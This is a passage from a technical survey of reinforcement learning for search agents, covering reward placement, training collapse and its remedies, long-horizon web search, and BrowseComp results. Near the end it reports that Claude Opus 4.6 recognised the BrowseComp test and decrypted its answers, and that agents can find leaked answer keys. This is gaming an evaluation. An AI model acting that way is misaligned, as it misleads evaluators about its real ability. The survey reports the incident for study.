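IGPO beat the outcome reward by half a point in one setting and lost by 16 points with the base model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weak model's probabilities are too noisy to show which searches helped. With Qwen3-8B, the agent searched too much because IGPO rewards every informative turn even when the answer is wrong. Of the documents the agent retrieved, 40% repeated earlier results.

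### Why did rewards for retrieval fail in 2025?

As described earlier, Jin and colleagues' bonus of 0.1 for retrieving the reference answer lowered EM in three of four tests. GCA checks for evidence in much the same way, by looking for the answer's text in the search results, but with reported gains. The crudeness of this check was therefore probably not the main reason the bonus lowered EM.

The placement of the reward is a more likely cause. The 2025 bonus went to the whole attempt, so it also rewarded the wrong answer at the end. If only one attempt in a failed group of five earns the bonus, GRPO's division by the standard deviation inflates the bonus to an advantage of +2, just as it inflated small search penalties. That advantage also applies to the wrong answer. PPO has no such division, yet its scores also fell, so the inflation cannot be the full explanation. ECA and GCA credit the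 searches separately and keep the adjustments small. Wang and colleagues found that spreading step credit over the whole attempt was worse than giving no step credit, which supports the view that placement matters.

Placing credit on individual steps does not guarantee a gain either. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, StepSearch scored at most 23.5, below Search-R1's 26.3.

More stable training on outcome rewards closes part of the gap. Wang and colleagues trained agents with RLOO, which scores each attempt against the average of the others in its group. At 7B, RLOO reached 40.6, recovering 2.7 of the 4.8 points between GRPO and ECA, but at 3B it did worse than GRPO. Xu and colleagues' best recipe, which has no step credit, reached 44.2 with a 7B model, higher than ECA's 42.6, though in a different test bed. GCA's result is harder to explain this way, because the best 3B agent trained without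 step credit in Jin and colleagues' tests averaged 38.9, about four points below GCA's average over three training runs.

All these experiments use questions that a few searches can answer, so only a few steps could deserve credit for the outcome. On household tasks, *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) found that an agent trained with GRPO lost 2.9 percentage points of success for each additional turn a task required, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained with turn-level credit. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) points out that several earlier process-reward methods for search, including SmartSearch, were never tested on questions that take dozens of steps, where step-level credit should matter most.

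## Why does training collapse, and what prevents it?

Training collapse is a sudden and lasting fall in reward during training. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) count a run as collapsed if its average reward reaches 98% of its peak and later stays below 80% of the peak for five steps in a row. The collapse begins at the first of those five steps. By this definition, a seven-billion-parameter agent they trained with plain GRPO collapsed at step 58 of 205.

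Developers can go back to a copy of the model saved before the collapse, but they lose whatever the agent would have learned in the remaining steps.

### What the logs show

The reward is often one of the last measurements to change. Researchers also track several others:

- Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It rose slowly and then sharply in the runs that Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, analysed. In Wu and colleagues' runs, it rose while the model wrote garbled text and fell again when the model began repeating single words.
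- The size of the gradient shows how strongly each update pushes on the weights. Deng and colleagues saw it stay steady for about 120 steps and then explode.
- The answer rate is the share of attempts that end in an answer. It fell in one of Xu and colleagues' runs, while the answers that the agent still gave were about as accurate as before.
- The number of valid searches can be misleading. It barely changed in Deng and colleagues' runs, even as entropy soared.

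### How correct attempts become less likely

Training should make correct attempts more likely. Deng and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to its correct attempts during GRPO training on Natural Questions, and found three phases:

1. At first the reward rose, but the probability of correct attempts hardly moved.
2. From about step 60 to step 120, this probability fell slowly. The reward was still rising and the gradients looked normal.
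3. After about step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly and the reward began to fall. The exploding gradients then ruined the model.

In the second phase, a model can succeed more often even though each particular correct attempt becomes less likely. For example, if it goes from producing one correct wording with probability 0.4 to producing four with probability 0.15 each, its success rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

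Deng and colleagues call the problem lazy likelihood displacement. It arises because an update that makes a wrong attempt less likely also affects similar text in correct attempts. They prove that the harm grows when the wrong attempt resembles a correct one and when the model assigns a low probability to the wrong attempt. The second condition follows from the gradient on a token's raw score, which is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. For the same advantage, the gradient is nine times as large for a token with a probability of 0.1 as for one with a probability of 0.9.

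Search agents often meet both conditions. Many wrong attempts begin with a good query. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong attempts returned the same documents as in a correct attempt. In one pair of attempts, the agent had to name the winner of the 2015 final of the NRL, an Australian rugby league competition. It sent nearly the same query both times, but answered "North Queensland Cowboys" in one attempt and "North Queensland" in the other. The second answer scored 0, so training penalised a query almost identical to the one it rewarded.

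In the worked Scurr group, the shared first search still had a positive total of +0.5, but that sum gave every attempt the same weight. Unlikely wrong attempts produce larger updates, and in Deng and colleagues' version of GRPO every token counts equally, so long wrong attempts also outweigh short correct ones.

The other condition comes from the retrieved passages, which differ from anything the model would have written. Loss masking leaves these passages in the context, and the model gives lower probabilities to what it writes after them. In both model sizes Deng and colleagues tested, this effect grew with each round of searching. Lower probabilities lead to larger training updates, which lower the probabilities further.

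Deng and colleagues also measured the effect of single updates. They took 50 training questions, sampled eight attempts at each, and kept the questions with both right and wrong attempts. For each remaining question, they applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model. When the copy came from steps 120 to 140 of training, the update made the correct attempts less likely on more than half of the questions.

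### A penalty for falling probabilities

Their remedy, LLDS, adds a term to the loss that resists such falls. For each token in an attempt with an advantage of zero or more, it calculates

Δ = ln π_old − ln π_new,

which is positive if the token has become less likely. If the Δs in a turn add up to more than zero, the program adds up the positive ones, averages over tokens and multiplies by a weight λ, usually 0.2. Suppose a turn has three tokens with Δs of 0.30, 0.05 and −0.10. They add up to 0.25, so the penalty applies, and it counts 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. If the third were −0.50, the whole turn would have become more likely and there would be no penalty.

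Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps with all four models that Deng and colleagues trained, and adding LLDS prevented the collapse in every case. The effect of LLDS depends on its weight, λ. In one comparison, λ = 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, while a run with λ = 0.2 was still stable at step 500. The table gives average EM over the usual seven datasets.

| Model | Plain GRPO | With LLDS | Reported relative gain |
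|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 31.2 | 44.0 | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruction-tuned | 33.6 | 44.1 | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.0 | 48.0 | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned | 39.6 | 48.3 | 22.0% |

The gain in the first row should be 41%. The reported 45.2% matches a baseline of 30.3, the score of an agent trained only on Natural Questions. This row also uses a variant of LLDS that protects the final answer less until the agent averages two searches per question. With standard LLDS, the 3B base model trained stably but kept searching only once per question, and it scored 36.0.

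The baselines are Jin and colleagues' published scores for Search-R1 from before its training collapsed, not new runs. The gains for the 3B and 7B base models shrink to about 15% and 14% when compared with Jin and colleagues' later GRPO agents, which also had a format reward.

### Balancing rewards and penalties

Wu and colleagues blame the collapse on an excess of negative advantages. GRPO's advantages sum to zero across the attempts in a group, but not across their tokens, and wrong attempts may contain more tokens. In Wu and colleagues' runs, negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. They suggest that training kept making the model less likely to produce well-formed text that had led to wrong answers, and did too little to reinforce coherent language.

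Their method, CalibAdv, makes three changes to GRPO. With the 7B model, they added them one at a time:

- The harness writes the tag that opens the model's reasoning, so training no longer changes that tag's probability. Average F1 rose from 49.2 to 52.6, and the run no longer collapsed, but 7.4% of the outputs were still close to gibberish.
- A search in a wrong attempt gets a smaller penalty if it found documents that correct attempts also found. F1 rose to 56.3, and the share of near-gibberish fell to 6.7%.
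- The program enlarges the positive advantages on final answers until they match the negative ones in total. F1 rose only to 56.7, but the gibberish disappeared.

In the Scurr group, the second change would remove the −0.5 penalty on attempt 5's two good searches. By this test, about 44% of the intermediate steps that GRPO penalised were probably correct.

Wu and colleagues also varied the balance, using a 3B model without the first two changes. Exact balance worked best. Smaller positive advantages led to garbled text and collapse, while larger ones kept training stable but lowered the agent's peak reward. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in the logs because the experiment changes the suspected cause.

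### Withheld answers and runaway reasoning

Training can also collapse with PPO. When Xu and colleagues trained agents with PPO and an F1 reward, the agents increasingly gave no answer. Penalties of 0.1 for never searching and 0.1 for not answering fixed this. With these penalties, a missing answer scores less than a wrong one. The table gives averages over the seven datasets.

| Reward | EM, 7B | F1, 7B | EM, 3B | F1, 3B |
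|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| EM | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with both penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Without the penalties, training on F1 produced a lower F1 than training on EM did. An F1 reward can avoid this failure. ReSearch, described earlier, gave 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer, which also made answering more rewarding than not answering.

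The penalty for not searching works against methods that teach agents to search less. A correct answer earns 0.9 from memory and 1 after a search, so the agent learns to search even when it knows the answer. This penalty may also be unnecessary. The agents' problem was that they failed to answer, but Xu and colleagues introduced the penalty for not searching at the same time as one for missing answers, so their results do not show whether the penalty for missing answers would have been enough.

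Search-R1's prompt caused a different collapse. It requires the model to reason between tags whenever it receives new information. The model eventually produced more and more reasoning tags, its responses grew longer and its reward collapsed. One agent, asked when the first *Curious George* book came out, found a passage with the date 1941 and then wrote "1941" between reasoning tags over and over without answering.

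A shorter prompt that only describes how to search and answer kept training stable. It also raised average EM from 28.9 to 29.7 for the 3B model and, as mentioned earlier, from 40.3 to 42.2 for the 7B model. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model learned to add more and more tags because outputs with more tags tended to have higher rewards. Before the collapse, the correlation between the number of tags and the reward was 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. This fits their explanation but does not show that the tags caused the higher rewards.

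With the shorter prompt and an EM reward, GRPO often collapsed, while PPO and REINFORCE did not. REINFORCE's small accuracy lead with the 7B model, reported earlier, comes mostly from how Xu and colleagues calculated the averages. They gave single-fact and multi-hop questions equal weight for REINFORCE and GRPO, but used a plain average over the seven datasets for PPO. With plain averages for all three, the methods are nearly tied, at 42.5 for REINFORCE and 42.2 for both PPO and GRPO. REINFORCE still used the fewest searches, and its accuracy lead was clearer with the 3B model.

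### Other suspected causes

Most training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to update the model. The two can calculate different probabilities from the same weights, for instance because they round numbers differently. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a multimodal model, not a search agent, reports that a mismatch in one or a few tokens often triggered a collapse. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the generating program but only 0.01 in the training program, while the probabilities of other tokens differed by about 0.001. Training then treats the token as very unlikely and makes a large update based on it, even though the generating program produces it often. Filtering out the affected data prevented the problem.

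Compressing the model to speed up generation can widen the gap. In Verma's tests, the KL divergence between the original and compressed models was 6.86 with a four-bit format called AWQ and 0.0055 with an eight-bit format. The text may look normal in both cases, so a developer has to compare the probabilities to detect the gap.

*Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) attributes collapse in search agents to a sharp fall in ρ, the ratio of a token's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. PPO and GRPO both scale a token's update by ρ, so a correct token with ρ = 0.1 gets only a tenth of the update it would get at the same current probability with ρ = 1, and it recovers slowly. The proposed remedy scored 10.6 points higher than Search-R1.

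The tags themselves may be a weak point. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can make the tokens that control tool use far too likely, which breaks the format of the calls. This fits the multiplying tags that Xu and colleagues saw and the benefit that Wu and colleagues got from leaving one tag out of training. In the 2026 paper, alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training was more stable than applying both at once.

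Malformed output can also keep a collapsed model from recovering. In Dou's GRPO run, every attempt at every question eventually broke the format and received the minimum reward of −2, which made all the advantages 0. This explains why the run did not recover, but not why the first malformed attempts appeared.

Zhao and colleagues mention another explanation, from a study called RAGEN-2. In that study, the model's outputs came to follow a fixed template regardless of the question, and noise outweighed the useful part of the gradient.

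### Five attempts to control entropy

Verma describes training a search agent from Qwen3-4B, with a different way of controlling entropy in each of five versions.

| Version | Control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| 2 | Large bonus for entropy | Entropy exploded and the text became incoherent |
| 3 | Smaller bonus | Entropy exploded more slowly |
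| 4 | Higher upper limit on each update | Entropy fell later |
| 5 | Clip-Cov | Entropy swung up and down, then drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64 |

Clip-Cov identifies tokens that are already likely and that the update would make even more likely. It scores each token by multiplying how far its probability exceeds the average by how far its advantage exceeds the average, then leaves the highest-scoring 0.02% of tokens out of the update.

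Entropy fell in the first version, whereas Deng and colleagues saw it rise, so this may be a different failure. Verma's agent stopped trying new approaches, so its attempts became alike and learning stalled, but its reward could still look steady. That would not count as a collapse under Wu and colleagues' definition.

The evidence for Clip-Cov is thin. Verma logged the entropy only at certain points and interpolated the curves between them. The fifth version's accuracy on TriviaQA also varied, from 66.7% in a test with about 36 questions to 55.6% and 44.0% in two tests with 500. In a separate comparison, a run without Clip-Cov did not collapse, although its accuracy fluctuated. A run rewarded only for F1 collapsed, with the agent searching far too often. Extra rewards and penalties for the agent's behaviour therefore seem to have done more than Clip-Cov to prevent collapse.

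Verma also found a possible early warning. In a set of failed runs, the number of turns per question rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving the model and intervening when the turn count exceeds 1.5 times its usual level. This alarm would miss some collapses, such as those in Deng and colleagues' runs, where search counts stayed steady.

To prevent collapse, *S³-R1* (2026) combines a higher upper limit on updates, an entropy bonus and a cap on the penalties from negative advantages. The first two failed when Verma used them separately, but the three may work better together.

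### Which explanations have faced a direct comparison?

Wu and colleagues compared several remedies using the same training questions and search engine. The table shows when each run collapsed. SimpleTIR, an earlier method, leaves out attempts containing a turn with neither a valid search nor an answer.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | Step 58 of 205 | Step 292 of 410 | Step 40 of 205 |
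| SimpleTIR | Step 65 of 205 | Step 310 of 410 | Step 54 of 205 |
| Deng and colleagues' regulariser | No collapse | No usable agent | No collapse |
| CalibAdv | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse |

Removing malformed turns delayed the collapse by only 7 to 18 steps, so these turns are probably more a symptom of collapse than its main cause. The regulariser prevented collapse with two models, but its agents scored about two F1 points below CalibAdv's. Wu and colleagues think it kept the third model from exploring. Deng and colleagues had trained the same model successfully with different questions and an EM reward, so the choice of questions and reward may also be responsible.

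Training can still collapse when individual steps are credited more accurately. Tree-GRPO collapsed at training step 147 with the 7B model. GiGPO did not collapse, but its agent averaged only 1.28 searches per question, so the experiment barely tested stability on long attempts.

This comparison doesn't settle whether Deng's or Wu's explanation is right. The two overlap, since both hold that penalties on wrong attempts damage behaviour that correct attempts need. A remedy's success is also weak evidence about the cause, because a rule against falling probabilities could help regardless of why they fall. The better evidence is that Deng and colleagues tested single updates and Wu and colleagues changed the balance, but neither group ran the other's test.

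REINFORCE could help decide between the two explanations, but Xu and colleagues describe their version inconsistently. In the main text, they say it has no baseline. Under EM, a wrong attempt would then leave the model unchanged, and the algorithm's stability would support both explanations. In the appendix, they say it estimates a baseline from five attempts per question. In that case it also penalises good queries in wrong attempts, and its stability is harder to explain.

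Nobody has run the same comparison for the mismatch between programs, the falling ratio or the over-amplified control tokens. Deng and colleagues object that a mismatch cannot explain why PPO is usually more stable than GRPO. But their own explanation concerns comparisons within a group, so it doesn't cover the collapses Xu and colleagues saw under PPO.

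## What changes when a search takes dozens or hundreds of steps?

Most of the experiments described so far used questions that an agent can answer with one to four searches of a fixed copy of Wikipedia. On the usual datasets, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed an average of 1.3 searches per question for Natural Questions, 2.1 for HotpotQA and 2.7 for MuSiQue (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026, *SAGE*). Research agents that work on the live web are allowed many more tool calls. Tongyi DeepResearch can make up to 128 per question (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025, *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*), and MiroThinker can make up to 600 (MiroMind Team, 2025, *MiroThinker*).

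A common test for such agents is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Unlike the question about Ruth Scurr's husband, which gives a name to search for, questions of this kind usually describe things without naming them. One of the Tongyi team's training questions describes a mounted regiment only by its commander, a mineral discovery, a commemorative coin and a war, then asks which regiment it was exchanged for in the 1930s.

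### Why long attempts are hard to learn from

Agents rarely succeed at long searches early in training. If an agent answers a question correctly in 2% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no correct answer 72% of the time, and an outcome reward gives GRPO no training signal from that group. *Long-MDR* (2026), a training recipe for agents that take more than 75 turns, addresses this by having a stronger teacher model guide the agent at first. It then raises the limit on tool use in stages.

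A long search also fills up the context, and an attempt that runs out of room counts as a failure, however good its searches were. *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter agent on the live web. Only 67% of the agent's attempts ended in a valid answer when the context held 64,000 tokens, compared with 99.9% when it held 128,000.

Live search is slow and expensive. *DR Tulu 2* compared it with searching local copies of the same kind of material. Live search cost $4,548 in search fees and kept each attempt waiting 186 seconds for results, compared with $17.52 and 0.8 seconds for the local copies. Live tools also fail at random, which can make a good query look bad. The Tongyi team's harness therefore retries failed requests, stores earlier results and switches to a backup search provider if necessary. The MiroMind team discards correct attempts with long runs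 of network errors so the agent does not learn from them.

A web search engine may also miss the right page because the query uses a different name for the same thing. *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that MiroThinker's successful and failed attempts differed in how similar the wording of queries was to that of their results. This is only a correlation, which could arise because the web contains more pages on the subjects of easier questions.

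Exact match (EM) is too strict for many of the answers, so these teams use a language model as the judge. Nong and colleagues' judge gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, so a partly correct answer can receive partial credit.

### Writing questions that need many searches

People take a long time to write hard questions, so developers have language models generate them. The MiroMind team starts with a chain of linked web pages, extracts facts that connect them, and makes the facts vaguer. For example, "Paris" becomes "a European capital", and an exact date becomes a season in some decade. A model then combines several of these clues into a question.

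A question that looks hard may take fewer searches than expected, so Xu, Han and colleagues test each question by having an agent try to answer it. Their generator receives a Wikipedia document and a target of three to seven searches, explores the corpus, and writes a question with its answer. A search agent then attempts the question four times. The question passes if at least one attempt reaches the generator's answer and the shortest such attempt uses at least the target number of searches. Otherwise, the generator receives the attempts and revises the question.

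Only 18% of the first drafts passed. After three rounds of revision, 50% did, compared with 47% when the generator wrote new questions without seeing the attempts, so most of the improvement came from having more tries. The test for correctness is fairly weak, because the same model writes and answers the questions and could make the same mistake twice.

Xu, Han and colleagues then trained agents with Search-R1's method on different sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct.

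| Training questions | New SAGE questions, 3B | FRAMES, 3B | New SAGE questions, 7B | FRAMES, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 15.9 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 26.2 |
| MuSiQue | 22.4 | 21.5 | 29.6 | 25.0 |
| SAGE | 28.5 | 23.8 | 38.1 | 32.3 |

FRAMES is the fairer test because people wrote its questions independently of SAGE. Training on SAGE's questions raised the seven-billion-parameter agent's FRAMES score by six points or more. On MuSiQue's test questions, though, training on SAGE was less than one point better than training on MuSiQue.

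### Separating warm-up from reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning, most developers train the agent to imitate successful attempts by stronger models or by an earlier version of the agent. This warm-up teaches it to use the tools and makes early successes more common. *MM-DeepResearch* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, collected 10,000 successful attempts for this stage. Developers filter the attempts first, because even strong models repeat themselves and call tools incorrectly.

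*WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the warm-up and reinforcement learning stages separately. Its warm-up data includes attempts in which the agent proposes a wrong answer, checks it, rejects it and searches again. During reinforcement learning, the agent can submit several answers to the same question and sees each answer's F1 score. Every submission reduces the reward, and in tests the agent can submit only one answer. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model.

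| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Tool calls | SimpleQA accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 3.6 | 65.4 | 3.8 |
| Warm-up | 68.8 | 13.4 | 76.2 | 10.8 |
| Warm-up, then RL with one submission | 67.3 | 7.4 | 76.0 | 6.2 |
| Warm-up, then RL with several submissions | 70.9 | 7.9 | 78.9 | 8.6 |
| RL without warm-up | 0.0 | no valid calls | 0.0 | no valid calls |

Warm-up added 5.9 and 10.7 points. The full version of reinforcement learning added only 2.2 and 2.7, but it cut tool calls, by 41% on HotpotQA. The reinforcement learning stage took just 100 training steps, with 96 attempts per step and up to 30 turns per attempt.

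In the MiroMind team's experiments, by contrast, the 30-billion-parameter MiroThinker agent made many more tool calls after reinforcement learning. It scored 8 to 10 points higher on average than the version that had only imitated other agents. Some of that gain may come from a stage between imitation and reinforcement learning, in which the model learned to prefer correct attempts over incorrect ones. The WebSeer and MiroThinker results are compatible if the best number of calls depends on the question. WebSeer's warm-up had taught it to make 13 calls on HotpotQA questions that need about two searches, whereas MiroThinker was answering BrowseComp questions.

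Warm-up can also do harm. It lowered the scores of WebSeer's seven-billion-parameter version by 5.9 points on HotpotQA and 1.2 on SimpleQA, and the smaller versions often collapsed during reinforcement learning. The WebSeer paper concludes that an agent needs a large enough model. However, Nong and colleagues successfully trained a nine-billion-parameter agent without describing a separate warm-up stage, and Chen, Faria and colleagues trained one with four billion parameters. WebSeer used Qwen2.5, whereas Nong and colleagues started from the newer Qwen3.5, which could already use the tools and gave a valid answer in 88% of its attempts.

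### Rewards and search engines for long attempts

The Tongyi team trains its agent first by continued pre-training on records of agents at work, then by imitation, and finally by reinforcement learning. In the last stage, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The team drops questions that the agent always or never answers correctly, and replaces questions that have become too easy.

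The agent learned to adapt the length of its attempts to its token limit. The team trained versions with limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens on questions chosen to suit the largest limit. During training, the 64,000-token version's attempts grew longer, while the 32,000-token version's became shorter because long attempts never earned a reward. The 32,000-token version still improved, but it reached a lower final reward.

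Nong and colleagues instead reward searching directly. A fully correct answer earns 0.9, plus 0.0045 for each tool call up to 30 calls, while a wrong answer earns no bonus. Their agent improved by 8.7 points on xbench-DeepSearch, 3.9 on WebWalkerQA and 2.1 on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp. But when every attempt in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can magnify the bonus, as it did small search penalties, and encourage needless calls.

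An agent trained with simulated search can work on the live web. Chen, Faria and colleagues built local collections for general web search, finance and science, and added pages that an agent would be likely to look for. On the live web, their agent's average accuracy was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training with live search and 38.2% after training in simulation. The Tongyi team uses a local copy of Wikipedia to try out training methods quickly, then trains the final agent on the live web.

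### Opening pages, running code and delegating

When searching and opening a page are separate actions, the agent must decide from short excerpts which pages to open. In MiroThinker and WebSeer, the agent asks a question about the page and a language model answers it from the page's text. This saves space in the agent's context, but the agent may then base its answer on a summary that left out something important.

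An agent that can run code can use it instead of searching to calculate a date or sort a list, and can check a result before answering. But using code can also introduce new errors, and MiroThinker sometimes tries to read web pages with code when its page reader would be faster.

Context management affects whether an agent searches again. MiroThinker has a 256,000-token context window and a limit of 600 tool calls, which leaves only about 430 tokens per call if it makes them all. Its harness therefore keeps the agent's reasoning and queries but only the five latest tool results. If each turn produces 300 tokens of the agent's own text and 2,000 tokens of results, the full history after 100 turns would take up 230,000 tokens, while the shortened one would take up 40,000. Nong and colleagues shorten the history in the same way. In their experiment, the reward rose steadily with this shortening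 but stayed flat without it.

Because earlier results are gone, the agent now has to write down any fact it will need later, and repeating a search can make sense. In another mode, the Tongyi agent keeps only the question, a running report, and its latest action and result. That allows very long searches, but a detail missing from the report is lost unless the agent finds it again.

Delegation lets several agents work at once. In the Tongyi team's "Heavy Mode", agents research the same question independently, and another model writes the final answer from their reports. This raised the BrowseComp score from 43.4% to 58.3%. A single agent finds the answer at least once in three attempts on 59.6% of the questions, so much of the gain could come from choosing well among several attempts. Stronger models benefit less. According to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a list of published scores, Claude Opus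 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% with several agents. An agent that stops too early does less damage in such a system, because its answer isn't final. But the agents may all make the same mistake, and each one adds to the cost.

### Where long searches go wrong

In August 2026, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. All six used the same harness and retriever. People had marked which documents were enough to derive each answer, so the researchers could check whether an agent had found them. The table gives the median number of searches per question.

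| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Share of key documents found (%) | Searches | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 33 | 12.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 30 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 19 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 21 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 22 | 16.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 14 | 9.8 |

The most accurate agent searched least and the least accurate searched most, but agents search longer when they are failing, so this does not show that searching less would help. Comparing agents on the same question is more informative. On the 366 questions where some agents found a key document and others did not, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

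For five of the agents, more than half of the errors came from never finding a key document. Kimi K2.6 more often found one and still answered wrongly. Agents with similar scores therefore need different improvements. DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly needs better queries, while Kimi K2.6 would gain more from checking its evidence.

Between 78% and 94% of searches found no new relevant document. The researchers estimate that with a limit of 20 searches, the agents would have kept 86% to 92% of their correct answers. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that an agent stopped after 20 searches would still have given the same answer. A limit would also not help an agent that is searching in the wrong place.

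One question asked for the official bird of a state and gave clues such as the state's population growth and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the state was outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that did not fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 checked American states one by one and found the correct answer, Idaho's mountain bluebird. On another question, Kimi K2.6 again tried many possibilities but ran 90 searches without success, while GLM 5.1 identified the key person and answered correctly.

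Search results filled 66% to 85% of the agents' context, far more than the pages they opened, which helps explain why the Tongyi agent so often ran out of space. The harness also rejected 11% of the Tongyi agent's search calls because the agent had learned in training to send a list of queries, while the harness expected a single query. A trained agent's score can therefore partly reflect how well the harness matches its training. This may also be true of Nong and colleagues' lead of up to 23.8 points over a later version of MiroThinker, which gave a valid answer in only 60% of its attempts in their harness.

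### BrowseComp scores and leaked answers

In late 2025, the Tongyi agent scored 43.4% on BrowseComp and the largest MiroThinker 47.1%. By autumn 2026, the best systems scored above 90%. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the state of the art in browsing at its September launch. Steel.dev ranks it second, behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which it lists at 92.2%, but notes that the table published with Astra lists Sol at 90.4% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. The same model's score evidently varies with the setup, so a gap of one or two points means little.

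OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, tested four models with different search providers and search budgets in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 89.0%, using Perplexity's search engine and a budget of 25 turns. The margin of error ran from 86.2% to 91.3%, and most of the differences between the leading systems fall within it.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that some BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, where agents can find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Steel.dev lists a revised score of 83.7% for that model. An agent may find a leaked answer just by searching for the question's wording, and its score then makes it look better at research than it is.

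The MiroMind team blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many datasets, but answers can still leak through other sites. A fixed collection such as BrowseComp-Plus keeps leaked pages out of the search results, but it can't test whether an agent copes with a changing web, and a model may still have seen the answers in training.

### Which findings from Wikipedia hold up?

The best-supported finding is that agents can learn on a fixed collection and then use a different search engine. Jin and colleagues found this with small agents tested on Google, and Chen, Faria and colleagues found it with much longer searches. WebSeer's reinforcement learning used only Wikipedia pages. When He and colleagues switched the agent from a local copy to the open web, its accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.6% on the four datasets it had trained on and fell from 59.1% to 57.7% on three others.

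An outcome reward also still works for long searches, since the Tongyi team uses nothing else in the last stage of training. But without a warm-up, WebSeer's model produced only malformed tool calls, whereas Search-R1 learned to search without one. Search-R1's simple tags may partly explain the difference.

Penalties for wrong attempts can still destabilise training. The Tongyi team found that training on all failed attempts could lead to collapse, so they leave some out, such as those that reach the length limit before answering. This agrees with the earlier experiments on collapse. Both the Tongyi and MiroMind teams subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, but neither presents this as a test of whether the division matters.

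Over-search persists in long searches. In the August study, 58% to 74% of an agent's searches after it found its first key document added nothing new. The search boundary matters less here, because agents could almost never answer these questions from memory. They need to learn when to stop or change direction after many searches, but the methods that penalise unnecessary searches were developed on questions that need only a few.

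Tongyi DeepResearch, MiroThinker, WebSeer and LexiHorizon also do not reward the agent for abstaining. An agent that guesses after 100 failed searches can therefore get a higher reward than one that reports the answer is missing, just as it can under exact match on the Wikipedia datasets.
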